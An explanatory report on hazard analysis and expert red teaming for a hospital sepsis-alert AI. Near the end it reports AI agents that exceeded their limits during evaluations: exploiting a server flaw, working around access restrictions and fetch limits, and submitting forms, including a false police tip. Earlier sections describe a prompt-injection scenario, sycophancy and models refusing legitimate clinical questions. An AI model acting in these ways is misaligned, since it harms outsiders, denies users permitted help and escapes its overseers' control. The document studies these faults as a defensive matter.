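| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Patient gets the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Highest number for any failure | 168 | 576 |
| Failures with 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

If the hospitals had decided to act on every failure scored above 200, Team A's analysis would have led to no action. Team B gave higher scores, but the more important difference was in the rankings, since no failure appeared in both teams' top fives. Team A made 26 recommendations and Team B made 39, of which only nine matched.

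This comparison covered only two teams of volunteers, so other pairs might agree more. The overlap also depends on judgement, because the teams wrote at different levels of detail and Shebl sometimes had to match one entry with two or three. Even so, a hospital that commissioned only one of these analyses could not have known how much the other would differ.

### Estimating what both teams missed

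The overlap between two lists of hazards can help a developer estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose two teams analyse the sepsis tool separately. The Monday team lists 40 hazards, the Thursday team lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. The Thursday team has found 12 of the Monday team's 40 hazards, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the hazards that exist, its own 30 must be 30% of the total:

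40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams have listed 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards, so they have missed about 42. This calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The teams work independently and don't see each other's lists.
- At least one of the teams is equally likely to find any hazard, however obscure.
- Both teams analyse the same version of the tool and agree on what counts as part of the system.
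- Whoever compares the lists matches the entries correctly and removes any that aren't real hazards.

The assumption about obscure hazards is nearly always false. Any team is likely to think of a late blood result, but few will think of two patients with the same name. Lack of time probably makes teams even more likely to miss obscure hazards. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes a course on radiotherapy in which the groups had little time for discussion and mostly listed common failures from routine practice.

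When both teams find the same easy hazards, the estimate is too low. Suppose the tool really has 160 hazards, of which 20 are obvious and 140 are obscure:

| | Hazards that exist | Monday team finds | Thursday team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Obscure | 140 | 28 | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 30 and 12, so the formula still gives 100, but the teams missed 102 hazards instead of 42. Nine of the 12 matches are obvious hazards, which make both teams look more thorough than they are.

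A hazard that nobody on either team could know about doesn't affect the estimate. For example, if neither team includes anyone who works nights, neither list will include the login that the night nurses share.

The developer can reduce the error by sorting the hazards into obvious and obscure and estimating each group separately. In this example, that gives the correct totals of 20 and 140. However, the estimate of 140 depends on only three matches. With two matches it would be 210, and with four it would be 105.

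Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the teams described three more of the same hazards in such different words that nobody noticed the matches, the true overlap is 15, which lowers the estimated total to 80 and the estimated number missed to 25. The estimate will also be too high if one team is all nurses and the other all engineers, because they will tend to notice different hazards. Even if all four assumptions hold, chance variation makes 12 matches compatible with any total from about 70 to 140.

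The estimate is therefore useful mainly as a warning that hazards have been missed. If the lists from two similar teams overlap little after careful matching, the teams have probably missed many hazards, and a third team is worth recruiting. A large overlap is weaker evidence that the combined list is nearly complete, since both teams may be prone to missing the same hazards.

For Shebl's two teams, the formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. The teams listed 83 different failures between them, so they missed about 64 by this estimate. Each team found about a third of the estimated total, and together they found 56%.

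### Checking the lists against recorded incidents

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the same two lists with three years of the hospitals' incident reports. They found 22 relevant incidents involving the two antibiotics, 13 of which (59%) were of a kind the teams had listed.

Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, in which the patient didn't get the drug when it was due. Both teams included nurses, but neither had listed this problem, which was the most commonly reported. The teams had thought of many ways to give a drug wrongly but had apparently not asked what would happen if nobody gave it. HAZOP teams ask this when they apply the guide word "no", and STPA teams ask it about every action.

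The 59% is close to the 56% from the overlap estimate partly by luck. With only 22 incidents, its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 77%. The two figures also measure different things. An omitted dose counts once in the overlap estimate, as one kind of failure, but seven times in the incident comparison. The remaining two incidents were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a drip instead of a tablet. Team A had listed staff giving the drug by the wrong route, but the researchers didn't count this as a match. If they had, the 59% would have been 68%.

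Incident reports are also a poor record of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reading patients' records. Problems that staff don't notice are likely to be missing from both the reports and the experts' lists, so checking the lists against the reports probably overstates the share of hazards that experts find.

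Under-reporting makes it hard to judge the teams' scores. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or staff may report only a small fraction of these failures. The teams also rated most of the failures between 5 and 7 out of 10 for severity, although the reported incidents had caused little or no harm, possibly because the teams were imagining the worst case.

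The researchers also sent the lists to 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but hadn't taken part. Only three replied, all consultants. One pointed out that the teams had overlooked checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. Asking these staff took little effort and revealed serious gaps, despite the few replies.

Shebl and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not rely on FMEA alone. They advised teams to consult incident reports and audits as well as their own experience, and doubted that the numerical scores were necessary. A new sepsis tool has no incident reports yet, but the hospital will have reports of late blood results, patients with similar names and calls that went to the wrong ward. The team can read these after making its own list of hazards, so that the reports don't limit which hazards its members think of.

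### Evidence from chemical plants

The chemical industry has studied these problems for longer. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from an international data bank. They then judged which contributing causes would have been identified beforehand by four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA.

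Overall, the methods would have found about 55% of the causes: 66% of those involving physical equipment, 49% of those involving human actions, and 33% of those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' mistaken beliefs about the state of the plant were the hardest to identify.

These figures may be too high, because nobody carried out the analyses and the evaluators already knew what had gone wrong. The 55% is the success rate for all four methods combined, not HAZOP alone.

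In an earlier dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had separate analysts study the same object with HAZOP and another method, and compared the results with real accidents. The analyses produced a lot of useful information but had clear omissions. Suokas attributed the omissions partly to the methods, which guide people's thinking but don't work through every possibility as a computer program would.

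HAZOP's guide words can make an analysis look more complete than it is. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies with offshore oil and gas installations. They noted that completeness depends heavily on how well the leader and team interpret the guide words, and that a team can consider the right deviation and still not recognise its cause or consequence. Most of the companies had changed the industry's guidelines in their own way. Only a minority recorded an entry for every guide word. When an entry is missing, an inspector can't tell whether the team found no hazard or skipped the guide word.

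Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, called hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and said that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. Repetition may help. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) found that Indonesian oil and gas facilities identified their safeguards better when they repeated their studies, though identifying existing safeguards is a different skill from spotting new hazards.

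None of this research involved AI, so the percentages don't apply to the sepsis tool, but the methods would probably have similar weaknesses there. They were worst at finding hazards involving people, information and management, and most of the hazards around a tool that reads data and sends alerts are of these kinds. Engineers also understand a trained model less well than they understand a valve. A similar analysis of an AI system is therefore unlikely to find a larger share of the hazards.

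There is also no good evidence about how many more hazards STPA finds than FMEA. In a 2014 review of methods for control systems in nuclear plants, Teikari reported that STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed in some systems. This shows that STPA can find additional faults, but an analyst who uses any method after another team has finished will often find something new.

A fair comparison would need several teams for each method. Shebl's teams both used FMEA, and each found 33 failures that the other missed. If Team B had used STPA, readers could easily have credited STPA with those 33 extra failures, even though they came from using a different group of people.

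### What language models add

A language model can list hazards in minutes, which makes it an attractive way to fill gaps in expert analysis. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tried this on the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that uses AI to outline structures on cancer patients' scans and plan their radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the tool twice, listing 68 failures for one type of treatment and later 290 for the whole process.

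A team of physicists, software developers and quality engineers then asked four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for failures that the earlier analyses had missed. The models produced 190 candidates. The team removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were implausible, too vague or outside the process, which left 79 new failures.

Most of these were minor, with an average risk priority number of 36. Three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned who is responsible for checking the tool's work. In the worst, which scored 360, staff skip the manual quality checks because they assume that the software or a colleague has already done them. An earlier analysis had included a similar failure but attributed it to excessive trust in the software. Staff at two South African centres that use the tool agreed that the new risks were plausible, but said that their procedures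 already made most of them unlikely.

The models were much worse at scoring. Their average severity score was 7.3, compared with the experts' 4.1, and they also rated the failures as much harder to notice. Their average risk priority number was 110, three times the experts' figure. A hospital that relied on the models' scores would have spent a lot of time on minor problems.

It is unclear how much the models contributed to finding the 79 failures. Everyone on the team had at least three years' experience with the tool, and they guided the models through many rounds of questions. The study had no comparison group of experts who spent the same time looking for new failures without a model. It also didn't report how many of the 290 known failures the models could find by themselves, so it doesn't measure what the models missed.

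Some of the discarded entries may also have been more useful than they looked. For example, the team rejected "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as not meaningful. The entry is too vague to act on as written, but a junior nurse could probably have made it specific, for instance by describing a night shift on which nobody wants to phone the consultant about a doubtful alert.

Other studies have found more errors. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a test in which only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios that four leading models wrote were valid. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 suggested for an STPA. Much better models have since replaced these, so the error rates are probably out of date.

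*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. The models often produced useful candidate entries quickly, but common problems included generic or repeated entries, unstated assumptions, weak protective measures and missed rare hazards. The missed hazards matter most here because deleting bad entries doesn't show a team which hazards are missing.

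A developer could also use a model as the second team in the overlap calculation. This would cost little, but the result would be hard to interpret. The estimate will be too low if the model and the experts both list mainly well-known hazards, and too high if the model pads its list with generic entries that match nothing on the experts' list.

### Whether experts should see the model's list first

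The easiest way to use an AI model is to have it draft the list of hazards and ask experts to check it, but the experts may then spend their time correcting a plausible list instead of looking for missing hazards. Siddique calls this the "competence shadow" and models it mathematically.

Suppose that experts working alone would find 85% of the hazards and an AI model would find 65%. If the experts saw the AI's list first and this had no effect on them, they would also find 85% of the hazards it had missed, and the combined total would be about 95%. Siddique assumes that four things reduce their contribution:

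- The list narrows their thinking to 80% of the possible hazards.
- They spend only 30% of their effort looking for new hazards, and the rest checking the list.
- They keep only 70% of the hazards they find that the AI didn't, because they doubt themselves.
- Managers give them only 60% of the usual time, because the AI has already done so much.

Multiplying these together gives the total:

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68.

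The experts and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the experts would have found alone. If the experts make their own list first and the AI then suggests additions, they find about 90%. This estimate also uses assumed figures for how many good suggestions the AI makes and how many the experts accept.

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these effects in safety engineering, so the 68% is only an illustration. The assumptions are also fairly pessimistic. With these starting figures, showing experts the AI's list first does harm only if it reduces their ability to spot what the AI missed by more than about a third. The reduction could be that large, but it could also be much smaller.

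The result also depends on how many of the hazards the AI finds. Siddique says it would have to find at least 74% for this arrangement to match experts working alone, but the paper's own formula gives 84%. An AI that found 90% would beat the experts even if they added nothing. Current models may come close to this for hazards that an analyst can infer from documents, but they are likely to do much worse on hazards that only the ward staff know about.

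The closest experimental evidence comes from another field. Siddique cites a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The size of the effect may be quite different in hazard analysis, because the main danger is that people miss a hazard, whereas in the experiment the AI could lead them to a wrong answer. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse the same system with and without first seeing an AI's list of hazards.

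Until somebody runs such studies, it makes sense for the experts to write their own lists before they see the model's. The model's list takes only minutes to produce, so they lose little by waiting. They can then check whether each hazard on it could happen on their ward.

### Keeping qualified people in charge

Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a framework for using language models in the safety analysis of medical devices, where risk documents are expensive to write and have to be updated whenever a device changes. In a 2023 survey they cite, 91% of respondents named certification costs as a reason for withdrawing products from the European market.

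In the framework, the model proposes hazards, causes and protective measures, and links each to its supporting documents. For example, a manufacturer might change when an infusion pump sounds its alarm for a blocked tube. The model would retrieve the relevant requirements, earlier FMEA entries, test results and complaints, and might suggest that a late alarm could leave a patient without enough medicine. Automatic checks would flag duplicates, weak evidence and unstated assumptions. A qualified expert would then accept, reject, edit, merge or split the entry and record the reasons for important decisions.

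The paper gives several reasons for leaving the decision to the expert. Much of the relevant knowledge is in a company's private files, so a model may write something plausible that isn't true of the device. The same fault can also be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another, depending on how staff use the device. Finally, a risk score can influence which protections the manufacturer adds, even if the score is based on little evidence. The inflated scores in the radiotherapy study support this last point.

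Links to documents make it easier to check what is on the list, but they don't show what is missing. A model that reads only the hospital's documents would miss the night nurses' shared login, and an expert who only approves or rejects the model's entries might miss it too. The framework needs a separate step in which ward staff add hazards that are not in the documents.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet tested the framework. They plan to compare it with a model that has only a prompt and with one that can also retrieve documents, using unpublished cases that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. They would measure how many hazards on an expert reference list each version finds, how many unsupported claims it makes, and how long experts need to review the results. The comparison would be more informative if it included a group of experts who list hazards before seeing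 the model's list. Without that group, it wouldn't show whether the model's list had stopped experts from noticing hazards.

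## Experts trying out the system before release

FMEA, STPA and expert panels all start from a description of the system. Once the developer has a working version, experts can also use it, which reveals faults that nobody would infer from the description. For example, a nurse who has read the description may agree that she would notice the sepsis tool's warning about old blood results, but when she uses the tool, she may find that the alert window hides the warning until she closes it.

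Hands-on testing matters even more for systems that contain a large language model, because nobody can list everything one might write. An analyst can predict that it will misread some X-rays, but has to test it on X-rays to find out which ones. The results can also reassure the panel. If the panel feared that nurses would confuse two patients with the same name, and ten nurses in a row tell them apart on the real screen, it can give that hazard a lower priority but should still keep it on the list.

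This kind of testing is a form of *red teaming*, an organised attempt to make a system behave harmfully or incorrectly so that somebody can correct it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" played the Soviet Union in exercises.

### How a session runs

For the sepsis tool, a session could take one afternoon in a training room, with the finished software and invented patients.

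1. Decide what to test. The organisers write down the version of the software, the wards it is for, the harms they are looking for, and which results would delay the release.
2. Form small teams, each with someone who knows the ward and someone who knows the software. The nurse can tell that an alert makes no sense, and the engineer can look up which data produced it.
3. Build the tasks from real work. Each nurse describes her last night shift, and the team recreates parts of it, such as three alerts in ten minutes while a relative is asking questions.
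4. Record every task, including those that went well. The notes should cover what the person did, what the screen showed and what happened next.
5. Sort the faults by kind and by how badly they could hurt someone. Two people should do this separately, because they will sometimes disagree about what counts as a fault.
6. Fix the faults and repeat the tasks that revealed them. The team should also try slightly different versions, and some tasks that worked the first time, since a repair can break something else.

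The last step, confirming that the repair worked, takes more repetition than people expect. Suppose the agent that writes the hospital's shift summaries leaves out a patient's allergies in 30% of runs. If the repair did nothing, a single repeat would still include the allergies 70% of the time. The team would need nine correct repeats in a row to bring the chance of accepting a useless repair below 5%, since 0.7⁹ is about 4%.

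### Attackers and well-meaning users

An expert can test the system by playing an attacker, who wants it to do harm, or an ordinary user, who wants it to help. For example, a security specialist playing an attacker might hide instructions for the system in a referral letter. A nurse playing an ordinary user would type as she does at work every night, with the same abbreviations and spelling mistakes.

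The two kinds of session produce different evidence. Even a single successful attack can be a serious finding, whereas the harm from a fault that well-meaning users encounter depends much more on how often it comes up in normal work. The remedies also differ. A developer can try to block an attacker, but a system that refuses a doctor's question because it looks suspicious may leave a patient waiting.

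Sometimes an attacker and an honest user would write the same thing. *The PIEE Cycle*, a framework for red teaming clinical models, gives an example under the heading of social engineering. A plastic surgeon describes a patient who is due for a nose operation and has been forgetting her diabetes medicines. A test of her average blood sugar gave a value of 9, which indicates poorly controlled diabetes, but the surgeon says her diabetes appears to be under control and asks whether to go ahead. Somebody might write this to trick the model into approving a dangerous operation, or a tired surgeon might write it in good faith, and the patient is in equal danger either way. The model left the decision to the surgeon but strongly encouraged putting the patient's safety first.

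### The healthcare workshop of August 2024

In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop held on 15 August 2024, before a conference on machine learning in medicine. They asked the 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, to act as well-meaning users. The participants formed 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. They had about two hours and a choice of four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two models that anyone can download, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B.

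After a warm-up exercise, a clinician in each group described their daily work, and the group looked for places where a model might help. The participants then wrote realistic prompts, reported any answer that could harm a patient, and tried small changes in wording to see whether the fault went away.

The experts found 32 prompts that exposed a fault. The organisers afterwards sorted the faults into categories they drew from the findings. Some prompts exposed more than one kind of fault.

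| Kind of fault | Prompts | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Image interpretation failure | 6 | Misread or wrongly produced an image |
| Hallucination | 6 | Invented details or references |
| Anchoring | 5 | Fixed on an irrelevant or misleading detail in the prompt |
| Incorrect medical knowledge | 5 | Stated a medical fact wrongly |
| Sycophancy | 4 | Gave the answer the user seemed to want |
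| Omitted medical knowledge | 3 | Ignored or left out something important |
| Vagueness | 2 | Answered too generally to be useful |
| Training bias | 2 | Drew on non-medical material that didn't apply |
| Incorrect knowledge of rare or complex cases | 1 | Got a question wrong that needed deep expertise |
| Prioritisation error | 1 | Put diagnoses, tests or treatments in a poor order |

In one test, a participant gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a badly curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and asked it to work out what the surgeon had done. The model reported a significant improvement and described the spine as much straighter. A standard test of image reading would probably not include this trick, but a doctor could easily upload the wrong file and get the same false reassurance.

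Some of the other faults took medical knowledge to recognise. One prompt cast GPT-4o as a joint-replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain and a shooting pain down the back of her leg. The model recommended a total knee replacement, which might have looked sensible to a software engineer. The reviewers thought she probably had sciatica, a neurological disease or an inflamed bursa in front of the kneecap, none of which is a good reason to replace the knee.

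In another prompt, Llama was asked which of two patients should have priority for a liver transplant, but was given a severity score for only one of them. It assumed that the other patient's score was lower and put the first patient ahead on that basis. In a third case, somebody misspelled "metamorphopsia", a distortion of vision that can be a sign of eye disease, and Llama explained how caterpillars turn into butterflies.

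Two to four months later, the organisers repeated the prompts on the same four models and on a smaller version of Llama. They left out image prompts for models that couldn't accept images.

| Model | Its own faults that recurred | Faults from other models that it shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 of 17 | 4 of 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 of 9 | 16 of 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 5 | 11 of 21 |
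| Llama 3 8B | Not used at the workshop | 17 of 26 |
| Total | 27 of 37 | 62 of 103 |

Of the 37 faults, 27 (73%) recurred in the model where the participants had found them, though one of these returned as a vague answer instead of a sycophantic one. The mistaken knee replacement appeared in all five models. Balazadeh and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that many faults did not recur, and conclude that a fixed set of test prompts can't keep up with changing models.

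Model updates also only partly explain the other ten. Llama and Mistral are downloadable, so they normally stay the same until somebody replaces them, yet only seven of their 11 faults recurred. Random variation between runs probably explains much of this. If a fault doesn't reappear, the hospital therefore has only weak evidence that anyone has fixed it.

### Counting the good answers as well

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise at Stanford University that recorded good answers as well as bad ones. In it, 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals wrote 376 prompts. Each team included at least one doctor and one computer scientist or engineer. The organisers told participants to use realistic scenarios and not to add instructions that nobody would give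 in real care, such as telling the model to be racist.

The researchers ran every prompt through three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later through GPT-4o, producing 1,504 answers in total. Two medical students checked each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 303 answers (20.1%) inappropriate because of problems with safety, privacy, accuracy or bias. Just over half of those contained factual errors or made-up information.

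The share of inappropriate answers was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could be due to chance. The results for individual prompts are more useful to a hospital about to change models. All four versions answered the same 198 prompts appropriately and the same 12 inappropriately, and the results for the other 166 varied by version. For 81 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer and a newer version didn't. An upgrade can therefore cause failures on tasks that used to work, even if the new model is better on average.

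Indirect questions exposed faults that direct questions did not. The models answered no when asked whether it is appropriate to leave health information in a public place. But GPT-4 complied when a participant asked it to write a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace.

Participants also found problems by changing only the patient's race, name or sex in a prompt, which sometimes changed the advice. The models' suggestions for counselling white patients stressed empathy, while those for black patients stressed keeping records in case of a lawsuit. Either answer might look fine on its own, so a reviewer who saw only one could miss the problem.

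Many faults took time to confirm. In one case, GPT-4 cited three articles for its advice on pain. All three had appeared in the journals it named, but none supported the advice. An expert who has two hours to try as many prompts as possible may accept such an answer, which is a good reason to have someone else check the records afterwards.

A model can also be too cautious. GPT-4 refused to say what dose of an antidepressant suits a 92-year-old woman with depression and insomnia, a question that any doctor might ask. When the organisers of the 2024 workshop repeated its prompts months later, Gemini refused to interpret several medical images. Refusing prevents misreadings, but it would make the model useless to a doctor who needs help with an image.

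### Old models

All the models in these two exercises are more than two years old, and their developers have since released much better ones. One of the newest was GPT-4o, which Chang and colleagues tested in September 2024. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but neither exercise can show how many fewer, so a hospital shouldn't use the 20% figure to predict how a current model will perform.

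The prompts and categories may stay useful longer than the percentages. A tester can still show a new model the same X-ray twice, or change only the patient's race, and compare the answers. But once a prompt is public, a developer can train a model to handle it without fixing the underlying weakness, so testers also need new variations. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, turn to dynamic red teaming to fill gaps in existing benchmarks.

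### Why a session can't measure how common a fault is

Balazadeh and colleagues' 12 groups found 32 prompts that exposed faults in about 24 group-hours, or one per group every 45 minutes. Nobody recorded how many prompts the system handled correctly, so the failure rate is unknown. It would be about a third if the groups tried 100 prompts and about 3% if they tried 1,000.

Fault counts are also hard to compare between models because participants mostly chose to use GPT-4o. They reported 18 prompts that exposed faults in GPT-4o and only five for Llama. In the later repeats, GPT-4o shared the fewest faults with the other models.

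Chang and colleagues recorded good answers as well as bad ones, but they asked participants for difficult prompts that would expose weaknesses. Their 20% is the share of bad answers to hard questions. The share in ordinary use could be much lower, or higher if doctors' real questions differ from those at the event. To estimate it, the hospital needs a random sample of real tasks, as with any other reliability test. The hospital can use the session to help decide which faults to count in that sample.

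Faults may remain even after a session stops finding new ones. The 2024 workshop included specialists in cancer, liver disease, emergency medicine and children's medicine, but many other fields were missing. The Stanford event took place at one university, with prompts in English, and no clinical ethicist reviewed the answers. Some organisers have recruited more widely. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found red teaming in seven of its studies, including one that involved bioethicists as well as clinicians and computer scientists.

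Some faults also take longer than an afternoon to develop. Nurses looking for problems will examine every alert carefully. They won't behave like nurses who have had 500 false alarms since the summer, so the session would miss the hazard involving tired nurses that was identified through STPA. The team could invite nurses who have used a similar tool for a year and ask them to handle the alerts as they would on a normal night, but even they will probably try harder when somebody is watching.

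### A loosely defined practice

Developers and governments often cite red teaming as evidence that a model is safe. Feffer and colleagues argue that the term is too vague to be used this way. They examined six exercises by AI companies and others, along with 104 research papers, and found little agreement about what to test, who should do it, how long it should take or what to report. They write that treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about safety comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much.

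All six exercises found harmful behaviour, often of a kind that more systematic tests had missed, but no developer withheld its model as a result. The releases may have been justified, because the developers may have fixed the serious faults, but they often gave too few details for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had worked. Holding a red-teaming exercise is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the organisers of all six could have reported holding one whatever they found.

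Testing conditions also influenced the findings. Paid members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that were harder to trigger could go untested. Experts had more time, prioritized different risks and explored them in more detail, but whoever chose the experts also influenced which risks they explored.

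Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as a model explaining how to build a bomb. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong. Their objection seems weaker for a system with a known use, because domain experts can often settle whether an answer is acceptable for that use. For example, a hospital pharmacist needs a list of fatal drug doses to prevent overdoses, even though the same list is dangerous in a public chatbot.

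In reply to these problems, Feffer and colleagues offer a checklist of questions for organisers:

- Before the session, which version will the team test, with which safeguards? What harm is it looking for, how much risk is acceptable, and what would count as success?
- During the session, who is on the team and why? What expertise is missing? How much time, computing power and access do they have, and what are their instructions?
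- Afterwards, who may see the report? What did the exercise cost? Who will fix the faults, how will they check the fixes, and who holds them to account?

Balazadeh and colleagues used this checklist to plan their workshop and published their answers. These disclose a good deal, including that none of the participants, as far as the organisers knew, worked for the groups that developed the models. But the organisers' only answer about how much risk is acceptable was that it depends on the clinical work in question. The answers also don't cover who would fix the faults, presumably because none of the organisers could change the models.

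A hospital testing its own system can decide in advance what would delay the release. For example, it can write down that a missed alert for a patient with sepsis will delay the release until the team understands the cause, and name the person who will decide when to go ahead. Without such a rule, the team may agree that the session was useful and still release the tool on the planned date.

### Experts at the AI laboratories

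Some AI laboratories have given outside experts far more than two hours. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, which mostly involved models from 2023 or earlier, companies recruited specialists in fields such as national security, health care and law. Some could use versions of the models without the usual safeguards. According to two reports, red teaming lasted six or seven months before release.

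Companies now publish many of their test results in *system cards*, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, covers requests that break the company's usage policy, reward hacking, and the safety of agents that write code or operate a computer. It also assesses in detail whether the models behave as their developers intend.

These tests matter to the hospital too, since an agent that cheats at programming may also cheat at clearing a list of alerts. But they were done on the general model. The company that turns it into a ward assistant adds its own instructions, connects it to patients' records and gives it to nurses, and each of these steps can introduce faults that weren't there when the laboratory tested it.

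The hospital should therefore use questions from the checklist to ask its supplier which outside experts tried the system, in what field, on which version and for how long, and what changed as a result. Even if a biologist and a lawyer spent months testing the underlying model, someone still has to check whether the assistant understands the abbreviations a night nurse uses.

### Tests that reach outsiders

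Testing can itself affect people who never agreed to take part. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models on real computer systems:

- They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they shouldn't have.
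- They worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- They used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the forms included visa forms. In most cases, the model couldn't complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

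In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the public tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

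The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal. That seems fair for this tip, but only because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control stopped it. If the tip had got through, detectives might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person who lived nearby.

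Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. A list of forbidden actions always risks leaving something out, so listing the few permitted actions is safer. A detective or a visa officer could also have warned the company that submitting a form on a public website can start an investigation. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

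The hospital could make a similar mistake. If it tests its agent on the live ordering system, the agent may book a repeat blood test, and staff will wake a real patient at night to take the sample. The team should use a copy of the hospital's systems, with invented patients and no connection to the real laboratory. The copy won't have the usual delays and mistakes, so the laboratory manager should help to add them. During the session, alerts from the sepsis tool should go to spare phones, because a nurse on duty who receives one may leave a real patient to respond to it.

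## From identified hazards to a decision to deploy

The company that makes the sepsis tool has a long list of hazards from its panels, worksheets and test sessions, and someone must decide which of them should delay the release. One came from the laboratory manager, who said that blood results queue up whenever the emergency department sends a large batch of samples.

### The hazard log

A *hazard log* is a running record of every hazard that anyone has raised, what the company did about it, and who is responsible. When complete, the entry for the late results might look like this, with invented figures:

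| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Laboratory manager, expert panel, 3 March |
| Hazard | Tool scores patients on old blood results |
| Hazardous situation | Patient is developing sepsis; nurse takes the lack of an alert as a good sign |
| Harm | Late antibiotics, lasting organ damage |
| Risk at the start | 1 lasting injury a year (panel's range: 0.6 to 1.4) |
| Measures | Separate laboratory queue for ward samples; fixed rule on vital signs when results are old |
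| Tests | Four weeks of laboratory times; 300 simulated delays; records of 200 past patients |
| Residual risk | 0.05 lasting injuries a year |
| Accepted by | Medical director, 12 September, until the next major update |

The log should also keep the manager's own words. The remark about large batches shows that delays come in clusters, when the hospital is full and the nurses are busiest, whereas an entry reading only "late results" would suggest a random fault.

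The engineers could easily have missed this hazard because it arises outside their software. Bloomfield and Rushby write that failures of whole systems often result from drawing the boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its direct users. If the team decides not to act on a hazard, it should log that decision too, with the reason.

### Why a warning comes last

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they add a safeguard that works even if nobody notices the danger, and they use warnings and training for whatever risk is left. The AI Act puts its measures in the same order.

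The company could remove this hazard completely by building a tool that uses only vital signs. But if that tool caught 70% of sepsis patients instead of 80%, it would miss 50 more people a year to protect the four whose antibiotics now come late. A separate queue for ward samples removes most of the hazard with a much smaller downside.

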